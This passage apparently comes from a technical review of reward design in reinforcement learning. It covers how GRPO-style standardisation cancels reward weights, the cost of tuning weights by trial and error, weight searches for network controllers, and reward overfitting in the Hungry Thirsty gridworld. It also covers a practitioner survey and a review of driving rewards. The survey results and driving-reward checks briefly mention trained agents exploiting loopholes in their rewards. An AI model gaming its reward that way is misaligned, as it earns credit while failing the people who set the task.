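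Standardisation removes the size of a reward as well as its unit. For a yes-or-no reward with success rate p, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives a signal of √((1 − p)/p) for each success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each failure. If a server crashes in 1% of runs, a crash gets a signal of about −9.9 whether the designer set the penalty at 5 or at 500. Raising the penalty to deter crashes has no effect unless the designer applies the increase after standardising.

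Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies noise in terms that barely vary. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that this division sets a minimum level of noise in each update, and that the minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If ten runs are equally fair and their fairness scores differ only through measurement error, standardising makes those errors as large as real differences would be.

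### How group-relative training can erase weights

Some learning algorithms standardise rewards themselves, after the designer has set the weights. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same question and adds up each answer's rewards. It then computes each answer's advantage, the signal that makes the answer more or less likely in future:

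advantage = (total − group mean) / group standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, gives the example of a group of two answers with two yes-or-no rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. An answer that satisfies both objectives therefore gets no stronger signal than one that satisfies only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers, standardisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

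Normalisation can cancel weights in the same way. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and correct formatting has a weight of w. If both answers in a group of two are wrong and only one has the right format, the totals are 0 and w, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 for any positive w. A format weight of 0.01 then has the same effect as a weight of 1. This happens in groups of any size when the answers differ on only one term. On hard questions, where most answers are wrong, a term with a small weight can therefore determine the update.

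GDPO changes the order of the steps:

1. Standardise each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Standardise these sums across all the questions in the training batch.

After the second step, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. The third step stops the signal from growing as the designer adds rewards, and some training runs failed to converge without it. Ichihara and colleagues had already published a method that takes the first step and then sums the results with equal weights.

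Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO gives the same signal to different combinations of rewards with the same total, which *BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general. This objection is weaker, because a designer who adds rewards together has chosen to treat equal totals as equally good. One of their examples also fails. Three answers earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. They write that GDPO would give one, but with equal weights the two standardised rewards are exact opposites and also cancel to zero.

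### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues first trained models to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters are averages over five runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
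| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Dropping the division would preserve the difference between totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2), but here the model never learned the format. This is possibly because the division had been strengthening the format reward, whose range is only a sixth as wide, in groups where the answers were equally correct. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) separately proves that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up training under certain assumptions, and finds the clearest benefit on mathematics problems midway through training.

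The second task was mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. It produced fewer over-long answers in all fifteen. Its largest accuracy lead over GRPO was with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its answers without improving its accuracy on that benchmark.

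Other researchers' results are mixed. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares standardising each reward before adding them with standardising the sum, keeping everything else fixed. Accuracy held at its peak with the first method but peaked early and drifted down with the second. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to write code and found almost no difference between GDPO and GRPO at three of them. At the largest size, GDPO's average pass rate was 48.9%, against 47.3% for GRPO.

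CorrGRPO subtracts the group mean from the weighted total, then divides the result by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself. The written weights therefore keep their ratio within each group. CorrGRPO also preserves badly scaled weights, so throughput in Mbit/s would still outweigh latency in seconds by 470 to 1. It had the highest average pass rate at all four sizes, reaching 51.5% at the largest. In the two-answer example, however, it gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 for both pairs of totals, because the divisor doubles when the two rewards rise together. If CorrGRPO's higher pass rates hold up, this collapse, which motivated GDPO, may not be what limits performance.

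Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, raise a different objection, that under GDPO a reward the model almost always earns keeps its influence because standardisation magnifies the few remaining failures. Their method multiplies each weight by the share of the reward's range that the model has yet to earn, raised to a power the designer chooses. With a power of 1, a format reward that averages 95% of its maximum keeps a twentieth of its weight. The method gave better correctness than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics, with one training run per configuration. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may be unable to reach its nominal maximum. With a power of 1, a flawed reward that stalls at 60% keeps 40% of its weight however long training continues.

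### When the written weights still have little effect

Standardising each reward separately did not make the weights reliable controls in Liu and colleagues' own tests. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5. The proportion of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. GDPO applies its weights after standardising, so the cancellation in GRPO cannot fully explain this. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a model can learn to write shorter answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems, so it earns the length reward first at almost any weight.

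A conditional reward, which credits a short answer only if it is also correct, worked better. With GDPO, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-long answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this reward, lowering the length weight steadily increased over-long answers, as a designer would expect.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, draws a similar conclusion from four unsuccessful variants of GDPO. It recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of standardising them alongside the correctness reward. These runs are weak evidence against GDPO itself, since one variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable. The concern is still sound, because standardising every reward gives minor objectives as much influence as the main one unless the designer gives them lower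 weights.

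## The tuning loop and its cost in training time

Weights, units and normalisation all affect what a learner does, and a designer usually finds out how only by training it. Singh, Lewis and Barto described this search as a formal problem in 2009. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, build on their framework and define the best reward function as

R* = the R that maximises E[M(τ)], where τ is a run of the policy π(R, D)

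R is a candidate reward function, and D is the learning context (the algorithm, its settings and the environment). Training with R in D produces the policy π(R, D), and the task metric M scores each run of that policy.

The formula contains one search inside another. The learner looks for a policy with a high return under R, while the designer looks for the R whose trained policy does well on M. The best R may differ from M, because shaping the reward can help a learner with limited training time.

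M has to be a single number, or at least a rule for ranking results, so a designer with competing objectives has to settle some of the trade-off before the search starts, as the operator with the 50 ms latency target did. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the metric is often a hard problem in itself.

### Why each evaluation is expensive

E[M] depends on everything that happens during training, so the designer can't work it out from R alone. To score one candidate, the designer has to train a policy from scratch and measure how it performs. Continuing from the previous candidate's policy would be quicker, but the result would depend on the order the candidates were tried in.

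The score is also noisy, because the learner starts from random settings and picks some actions at random, and the traffic varies. Researchers therefore repeat each training run with several seeds, numbers that fix the random choices. Suppose the trained scheduler's latency has a standard deviation of 5 ms between seeds. With five seeds, the standard error is about 2.2 ms for a candidate's average and about 3.2 ms for the difference between two candidates. In the server example, five seeds are usually enough to tell eight servers (53 ms) from nine (45 ms), but not nine from ten (40 ms). Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

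The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that candidate is. If 125 candidates were equally good, the one with the best score would still look nearly 6 ms faster than it was. The designer can correct for this by retraining that candidate with new seeds, which takes more training time.

The designer also cannot tell from a single score how to change the weights, whereas the learner computes a gradient during training that indicates how to change the policy to increase the return. Estimating how the score changes with each of three weights requires training at least three more candidates. Even then the estimate may be useless, because the best policy can stay the same over a wide range of weights and then change abruptly, as in the server example.

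### How many runs a search needs

With K reward terms, the designer can fix one weight at 1, which leaves K − 1 ratios to choose. Trying every combination of v values per ratio, with s seeds each, takes v^(K−1) × s training runs. The scheduler has four terms, so three ratios. Five values of each ratio give 5³ = 125 settings, and five seeds per setting bring the total to 125 × 5 = 625 runs. With six terms, the same plan needs 15,625 runs.

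In the small grid game that Booth and colleagues used, one training run took between 186 and 511 seconds on a desktop computer, depending on the algorithm. Doing 625 runs one after another would take between 32 and 89 hours. If a realistic scheduler takes a day to train, the same number of runs would take 625 machine-days. Running them in parallel on more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing time.

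### Why tuning one weight at a time can fail

Designers can save most of this training time by changing one ratio at a time. Testing a starting point and then four other values for each of three ratios takes 13 settings, or 65 runs with five seeds per setting. This works if the best value of each ratio does not depend on the others.

Suppose it does, and only four policies are available, each scored from 0 to 10 on three objectives. The operator judges each policy by its worst score.

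| Policy | Latency | Energy | Fairness | Worst score | Weights at which it wins (latency, energy, fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, 0.2, 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0.2 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1, 0.2, 1 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1, 1, 1 |

The designer starts with weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.2 and gets policy A. Raising the energy weight to 1 gives B, which is worse, so the designer puts it back. Raising the fairness weight to 1 gives C, which is also worse. The starting weights now look like the best available, but raising both together would have given D, whose worst score is 5.

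Smaller steps would not help. With the fairness weight at 0.2, D beats A only if the energy weight is above 1.05, and it beats B only if it is below about 0.67. No energy weight satisfies both conditions, so the designer has to change two weights to reach D.

### A grid search for a mobile network

Eskandarpour and Soleimani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoS Aware Load Balancing in 5G*, searched over all their reward weights together. In their simulation, three base stations serve 45 phones. Once a second, the controller adjusts a bias that makes phones near each station's boundary more or less likely to connect to it, which moves phones away from crowded stations. The controller is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

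The reward has six terms: throughput, fairness, latency, packet loss, jitter (variation in delay) and handovers (switches between stations). Each runs from 0 to 1, using the 5th and 95th percentiles of earlier measurements as its limits. The search for weights had five steps:

1. List candidate sets of six weights on a coarse grid, with each set summing to 1.
2. Train a controller on each set, with the same training budget and several seeds.
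3. Discard any set whose controller averages more than 25 ms of latency or 5% packet loss.
4. Discard any set whose results are not Pareto-optimal among those that remain.
5. From the rest, choose the set whose results lie closest to an ideal point, which combines the best value that any remaining controller achieved on each measure.

The final weights were 0.35 for throughput, 0.20 each for fairness and latency, 0.10 each for packet loss and jitter, and 0.05 for handovers. Eskandarpour and Soleimani do not state the grid's spacing or the number of candidates. All the weights are multiples of 0.05, and a full grid at that spacing has 53,130 sets of weights. They presumably trained with only some of these sets or rounded the result, so they may have missed better weights.

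They describe the procedure as a way to avoid picking weights by hand. It replaces six abstract numbers with choices about outcomes, which an operator can discuss more easily, but it still involves judgements about the trade-off. The distance in step 5 gives equal importance to equal shortfalls on jitter and throughput, after rescaling, and the limits in step 3 can determine which weights remain. In the final tests, latency was 7.0 ms, far below its limit, but packet loss was 4.9%, so a packet-loss limit of 4.5% would probably have led to different weights.

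The weights also do not guarantee the limit under other conditions. Packet loss was 5.5% with 50 phones and 22.7% with 500. These figures are only roughly comparable with the 45-phone test, because throughput was 1.20 gigabits per second with 45 phones and 0.76 with 50, which suggests that the two experiments differed in other ways. Still, a designer who chose weights because they met a limit would have to check that they still met it whenever the load changed.

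Eskandarpour and Soleimani planned to test sensitivity to the weights by raising and lowering each one by 50%, then rescaling all six to sum to 1. Raising the throughput weight by 50% and rescaling takes it from 0.35 to about 0.45 and lowers the fairness weight from 0.20 to 0.17. Changing six weights in two directions gives 12 more settings, which would require 120 more training runs with the ten seeds used for the main results. They report no results for these changes and list sensitivity to the weights as future work.

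They did report the direction of some larger changes:

| Change to the reward | Effect compared with the final weights |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | Lower throughput and fairness; higher latency, packet loss and jitter |
| No fairness term | Much lower fairness, higher latency, similar or slightly higher throughput |
| Double the handover weight | Fewest handovers, but lower throughput and higher latency |
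| No penalty on abrupt changes of bias | Unstable throughput, more handovers |

The handover weight and the penalty on abrupt changes both limit the controller's switching. Eskandarpour and Soleimani therefore kept the handover weight small, because too strong a limit leaves phones on overloaded stations. The right value of each depends on the other, and tests that change them one at a time can't measure how much.

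### A random search over six weights

Maglione, Rakocevic and colleagues (2026) chose random candidates instead of a grid for another network controller, which they describe in *Deep Adaptive Rate Allocation in Volatile Heterogeneous Wireless Networks*. The controller splits a moving vehicle's traffic between two wireless connections. Every tenth of a second, it predicts how each connection will change and sets how much of that connection's capacity to use, at one of five levels from 30% to 100%.

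Its reward also has six terms. Three reward predicted growth in capacity, predicted falls in delay, and high expected quality. A fourth, pre-emptive term rewards the scheduler for changing its use of a connection in the direction of the forecast. The last two penalise changes from one step to the next (stability) and keeping both connections at the minimum (idleness).

Maglione and colleagues call hand-tuning these weights "prohibitive due to non-convex interactions". They drew 50 sets of weights at random and scored each one as

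S = mean reward per run + 10 × share of congestion events handled pre-emptively

Random search has an advantage over a grid because 50 random draws try 50 values of every weight, while a grid of 125 settings tries only five values of each ratio. If any of the best 5% of settings would satisfy the designer, 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one. But 50 draws cover a six-dimensional space thinly. Splitting each weight's range into a low and a high half gives 64 combinations, so some must go untried.

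The final column of this table multiplies each final weight by the width of the range that the term covered in training:

| Term | Range searched | Final weight | Observed values of the term | Weight × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 0.1 to 5 | 3.329 | −0.014 to 0.016 | 0.10 |
| Pre-emptive | 0.01 to 3 | 2.194 | −1 to 1 | 4.39 |
| Quality | 0.01 to 3 | 2.130 | 0.013 to 0.024 | 0.02 |
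| Delay | 0.1 to 5 | 1.332 | −0.007 to 0.009 | 0.02 |
| Idleness | 0.01 to 1 | 0.974 | −1 to 0 | 0.97 |
| Stability | 0.01 to 2 | 0.175 | −1.22 to 0 | 0.21 |

Maglione and colleagues' own measurements contradict their claim that the weights directly encode the relative importance of the objectives. They base the claim on every term staying roughly between −1 and 1. Throughput has the largest weight, but the pre-emptive term can move the reward about 44 times as far. Stability has one-nineteenth of throughput's weight and still moves the reward twice as far as throughput does. By this rough measure of effective weight, the search mostly produced a scheduler that earns reward for following its forecasts.

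The score S also depends too heavily on mean reward. In a later test, the final scheduler's mean reward was 157.9, while its 62.5% rate of pre-emptive handling would add only 6.25 to S. If Maglione and colleagues calculated the mean reward with each candidate's own weights, as the formula suggests, then doubling every weight would double the mean reward for the same behaviour. The search would then favour large weights on terms that are usually positive, whether or not they improved the network. Scoring candidates on a measure that does not depend on the weights, such as file transfer time, would avoid this.

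They also ran five analyses of their design, covering the forecasting model, its depth, the ranges of the reward terms, the number of capacity levels and the contribution of each component. None of these analyses varies the weights, so they do not show how much the result depends on the 50 draws.

### One gridworld and 5,196 reward functions

Neither network team tested its weights with a different discount factor or learning rate. Booth and colleagues tested such changes in Hungry Thirsty, a game small enough for hundreds of thousands of training runs. It comes from the 2009 work of Singh, Lewis and Barto. A program moves around a 6 × 6 grid with some internal walls, with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

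The program is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with 10% probability at each step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the program is not hungry, so it has to keep returning to the water to be able to eat.

A reward function for the game consists of four numbers:

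[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number, from −1 to 1. They removed functions that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained a program ten times on each one with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table estimating the future reward of each action in each situation. Each training run lasted 2,000 games. The score was the total number of steps without hunger over those games, so it reflects how fast the program learned as well as how well it played in the end.

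They repeated this with three discount factors and two learning rates. Three of the reward functions show what can happen when only the discount factor changes. The scores are averages over 1,000 new training runs, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Reward function | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] | 99,100 | 9,900 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 8,600 | 96,300 |
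| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,100 | 100,700 |

A designer tuning the reward would choose the top row over the middle one at γ = 0.99, but the middle row over the top one at γ = 0.5. Either choice would be wrong by a factor of about ten at the other value of γ.

The top reward fails at γ = 0.5 because its best policy becomes never to drink. Drinking lowers the reward from −0.05 to −0.1 per step until the program eats, and the food is at least five moves away. Staying thirsty indefinitely is worth −0.1 in total, while drinking and then walking to the food is worth at most about −0.17, because a reward six steps away counts for less than 2% of its value.

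### Rewards that differ only in scale and offset

A reward function can also fail even when it has the same best policy as one that works. Both [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] are the task metric multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Every game lasts 200 steps, so the shift adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the two functions rank all policies identically. Yet at γ = 0.99 they scored 98,100 and 17,600, respectively. At γ = 0.5, the second function was among the three best of all 5,196.

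The likely reason is the size of the totals the program has to learn. A penalty of 1 at every step adds up to about −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −2 at γ = 0.5. If the table of estimates starts near zero, the program needs many updates to learn a total of −100 before it can detect that eating improves the reward by 1.1.

This result means that the count of 625 runs leaves out part of the search. Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, but the overall scale and any constant penalty affect whether the learner finds it. Trying five values each for the scale and the penalty too would raise the number of runs to 15,625. Some algorithms standardise rewards themselves, which removes this part of the search but causes the problems with weights described earlier.

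### How far the rankings agree

To measure how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the reward functions in each setting and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which measures how often two settings put a pair of functions in the same order. Tau is 1 if the settings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

They also compared four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, the double deep Q-network (DDQN) and advantage actor-critic (A2C). The last three train neural networks, and training all three ten times on each of the 5,196 functions would have taken almost two years on their desktop computer. They instead used 107 functions that experts had written by hand in a separate study and that specified the task correctly at least in easy layouts.

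| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
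| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

For most of these pairs, the better of two rewards in one setting is also the better one in the other little more than half the time. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score is an average of only ten runs and many of the functions are nearly alike. Comparing two batches of runs in the same setting would help separate noise from real differences between settings, but Booth and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

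Their follow-up tests are better evidence. They compared the best reward for one setting with the top three from another, with 1,000 runs each. The reward chosen for the setting being tested did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the other two, the best reward at γ = 0.99, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.8 it scored 107,300 against 87,700, so they had picked the wrong reward for that setting when they used only ten runs per candidate.

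That reward also restates the task metric. PPO and A2C were the only algorithms that shared a best reward, and it was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1]. These cases suggest that a reward close to the task metric may transfer better than a heavily shaped one. This is not a reliable rule, since [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] restates the metric too. Even the reward that transferred across discount factors did worse at a learning rate of 0.25, with 53,800 against 76,700 for the best reward there.

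The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] produced the largest contrast between algorithms. Over 5,000 games, a DDQN agent trained with it spent 232,055 steps without hunger, or about 46 per game, while an A2C agent spent 107, or about one every 47 games. Booth and colleagues then trained each algorithm with it another 30 times, and the average scores were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. The gap was still statistically significant but had shrunk by nearly half, as one would expect after picking an extreme case from many noisy results.

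### Reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data but fails on new data. A reward function is overfit to the context in which a designer tuned it if some other reward function does worse in that context but better on average across a wider range of contexts.

How much this matters depends on the range of conditions in which the reward will be used. An operator who will always use the same algorithm with the same settings loses nothing if the reward fails with others. But the environment is part of the learning context too, and traffic rarely stays the same. These experiments varied the algorithm and its settings but kept the same game, so they don't show how well a tuned reward works when the environment changes. They also cover only one small game with a single task metric, in which thirst matters only because it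 prevents eating. A reward with several real objectives has more numbers to tune, but how strongly it would overfit is an open question.

Changing the algorithm can require tuning the reward weights again. Suppose a team uses 625 runs to choose weights for DDQN, then switches to PPO because it trains more steadily. Booth and colleagues could infer almost nothing about the ranking of rewards under PPO from the ranking under DDQN, so the team might need another 625 runs. A new discount factor or learning rate could also make retuning necessary, but designers often change these during the same project without rechecking the weights.

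### Biased comparisons between algorithms

Overfitting also distorts research that compares algorithms. If a team tunes the reward with its own algorithm and then trains another algorithm on the same reward, the second algorithm is at a disadvantage. Anyone who compared DDQN and A2C on [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] alone would conclude that A2C can hardly learn the game. The same bias affects ablations, which remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. Performance may drop because the component was useful, or because the designer tuned the reward with it in place.

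The 5G study may have this problem. Its weight search used only PPO controllers, and its main comparison is between PPO and another learning method, clipped double Q-learning. PPO had the better average on all six measures, but the margins were small, such as 1.20 against 1.17 gigabits per second and 7.0 against 7.1 ms, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap on every measure. If clipped double Q-learning was trained with the same weights, the tuning alone could explain PPO's lead.

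The bias is larger when the reward is also the measure of success, which Booth and colleagues note is common. Maglione and colleagues compare their scheduler with simpler ones by mean reward. Theirs scores 157.9, while one that always uses 65% of each connection scores −7.2. The fixed scheduler cannot earn the pre-emptive term, which has by far the largest effective weight, because it never changes its use of a connection. Most of the gap may therefore come from how the reward defines good behaviour. Their file transfer and video playback tests are more informative because those measures do not depend on the weights.

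Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. Researchers could then tune the second version separately for each algorithm and use the first to compare the results. This is fairer but takes more training runs. Tuning four algorithms with 625 runs each takes 2,500 runs, and a team limited to 625 in total would have about 156 for each algorithm.

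### Tuning the reward and the hyperparameters together

If the best reward depends on the hyperparameters, tuning one and then the other can miss the best combination, just as tuning one weight at a time can. Booth and colleagues observe that automated methods usually optimise the reward first, then hold it fixed while optimising other choices, such as the neural network's structure. They suggest that a joint search might do better, but did not test one.

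Maglione and colleagues also tuned the reward weights and the hyperparameters separately. Besides the 50 sets of weights, they ran 100 trials to choose the discount factor, learning rate and network size. These trials took about 350 hours of computing. Average reward made up 40% of the score in the trials, so the chosen hyperparameters depend on the weights, and the best weights probably also depend on the hyperparameters.

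In a joint grid search, trying three discount factors and three learning rates with every set of weights would turn 625 runs into 5,625. A random search can avoid this increase by drawing a new discount factor and learning rate with each set of weights. The number of draws can stay at 50, though they cover the larger space even more thinly. The designer then has to score every draw on the task metric, because returns calculated with different weights or discount factors are not on the same scale.

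## What practitioners report about their reward design

Published weight searches show what a careful team can do, but they are a poor guide to common practice. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 designers, 92% of whom reported using trial and error. That is the only figure from the survey in the paper's main text, and an appendix gives the rest of the answers.

They invited people from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, and offered them entry to a raffle for a $15 gift card. Only people who had designed a reward function in the past year could take part. Respondents could choose several answers to a question, so the counts for many questions add up to more than 24.

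Half of the respondents (12) had most recently designed a reward for a robotics task. Eight had worked on a gridworld like Hungry Thirsty, five on a task with several agents, five on an Atari or other game, and two on a classic test problem such as balancing a pole on a cart. Three named something else: a continuous control task, a racing game and a command-and-control task. Nobody named server scheduling or network routing.

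### First drafts and how designers judged them

The respondents gave these sources for the first version of their reward:

| Source of the first version | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Intuition about how the agent would learn | 15 |
| A reward function that someone else had written | 15 |
| Knowledge of how the agent should behave | 13 |
| A performance objective for the task | 10 |
| Demonstrations of the task | 6 |
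| A goal region | 1 |

A borrowed reward may be overfit to the original designer's algorithm or settings. Only ten respondents started from a performance objective, the option closest to writing down the task metric first. Thirteen built knowledge of how the agent should behave into their rewards, although Sutton and Barto, in their standard textbook, advise designers to reward what they want achieved rather than how the agent should achieve it.

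Fifteen respondents had shaped their reward and six had not. One did not know, one had tried shaping without much success, and one had used human feedback to shape the reward.

Twenty-two of the 24 practitioners had refined their reward by trial and error. To judge each version, 18 watched the agent's behaviour after training and 12 watched it during training. Fifteen plotted a performance metric, so at least seven of the 22 did not. Six plotted the return from the reward they were changing. This can mislead, since the return may rise only because the new version has larger weights.

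Just two respondents scored example runs. This is the only method on the list that does not require training a policy first, and a designer can do it with pencil and paper.

### What went wrong after training

Booth and colleagues also asked whether the respondents had observed suboptimal behaviour after training. Each possible "yes" combined what the designer saw with what they did about it:

| Answer | Respondents |
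|---|---|
| Yes, the agent used a loophole in the reward, so I changed the reward to close it | 7 |
| Yes, performance levelled off too low, so I changed the reward | 13 |
| Yes, performance levelled off too low, so I changed the algorithm or its settings | 11 |
| No | 4 |

Nearly twice as many respondents changed a reward because the agent had stopped improving as changed one because of a loophole. The two problems need different fixes, because a loophole means that some bad behaviour earns more reward than good behaviour, while an agent that has stopped improving may have a good reward but be unable to learn from it.

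At least four respondents responded to plateaus by changing both the reward and the algorithm or its settings, assuming the four people who answered "no" ticked nothing else. In that case, the 24 answers about plateaus came from at most 20 people.

### The 89% figure

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses a language model to write reward functions. Citing the survey, it reports that 92% of respondents used trial and error and 89% "indicate that their designed rewards are sub-optimal".

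The second figure appears in neither the main text of Booth and colleagues' article nor the survey appendix. It also cannot be a share of all 24 respondents, since 21 would be 88% and 22 would be 92%. Nor can it be a share of the 22 who used trial and error, since 19 would be 86% and 20 would be 91%. Four respondents saw no suboptimal behaviour, so at most 20 of the 24, or 83%, saw any.

The figure probably comes from counting ticks instead of people, so a respondent who ticked all three "yes" answers would count three times. The table has 35 ticks, and 31 of them (89%) are some form of "yes". This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Ma and colleagues do not say how they got the number and no other explanation has turned up.

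The difference between 83% and 89% is small for a survey of this size, since 20 out of 24 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 93%. The change in meaning matters more, because Booth and colleagues asked about behaviour that designers saw after training, not about the reward they ended up with. A designer who found a loophole, closed it and finished with an excellent reward would have answered "yes", as would one who kept the reward and changed the learning rate. A designer with a bad reward who never noticed the problem would have answered "no".

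### How much the survey can support

The 92% accurately describes the answers, but 24 people are too few to estimate the share among all practitioners precisely. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 74% to 98%. That range accounts only for the chance variation in a random sample, but Booth and colleagues used a convenience sample of volunteers from four institutions, whose habits may differ from those of engineers who build schedulers or recommender systems. Booth and colleagues do not report how many people they invited.

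Designers could also easily answer "yes" to the question, because changing one coefficient once counts as trial and error, as does spending months on fifty versions. Booth and colleagues did not ask how many versions people tried, how long each took or how they decided to stop.

The survey's biggest gap on competing objectives is that no question covered the number of objectives, whether the reward was a weighted sum, or how respondents chose the weights. Some of the 22 may have been adjusting a reward with a single objective and a few shaping terms. The survey therefore supports the claim that trial and error is common in reward design, but it does not show how many designers use it to tune trade-offs between objectives.

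A limited search for research from 2024 to 2026 found no newer survey of reward designers and no interviews with them. The nearest match was *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), a controlled study in which practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for a version of Hungry Thirsty on behalf of a domain expert, who supplied a ranking of 12 runs. The study tested whether a measure of agreement with such rankings helps people choose, so it provides little evidence of what designers do in their own projects.

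### Nineteen papers on automated driving

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) address competing objectives more directly in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. A car has to make progress, avoid collisions, obey the law and keep its passengers comfortable, and a reward for driving has to combine these. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020, thirteen from leading robotics and machine learning venues and six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They picked ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for details that the papers left out.

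Eight teams described how they designed their reward. All eight wrote a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by hand until the learner produced a policy that satisfied them. Booth and colleagues cite this result as if it covered every paper in the review, but Knox and colleagues had no such account for the other 11. The eight accounts are still more direct evidence about weight tuning than the survey, because these teams described the kind of reward they used as well as how they designed it.

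Knox and colleagues then applied eight checks to the rewards. The first five identify faults, and the last three give warnings that a designer should investigate:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no assurance that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 papers clearly used shaping; none of the 8 studied closely gave such an assurance |
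| Preference order | A run that people agree is worse earns a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours a gamble that people would refuse | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained policy behaves badly in a way that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
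| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve the learner's performance | 8 of 8 teams |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The counts have different denominators because Knox and colleagues lacked the information to apply every check to every paper. They left one of the ten closely studied rewards out of the second and third checks because collisions appeared impossible in its task.

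### Objectives and shaping terms

The shaping check separates real objectives from shaping terms, which look alike in a weighted sum. Penalties for fuel use and collisions both reflect real objectives, so a policy that burns a little more fuel to avoid more collisions can be better overall. A penalty for changing lanes is a shaping term, because lane changes aren't bad in themselves and the penalty is included only because good drivers tend not to weave. It also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

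A learner cannot tell the two kinds of term apart. If it gives up some safety to collect more reward for staying in lane, the return rises but the driving gets worse. The papers included terms for staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking other cars and keeping the turn signal off. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that classifying such terms is partly subjective, and counted two further papers as arguable cases.

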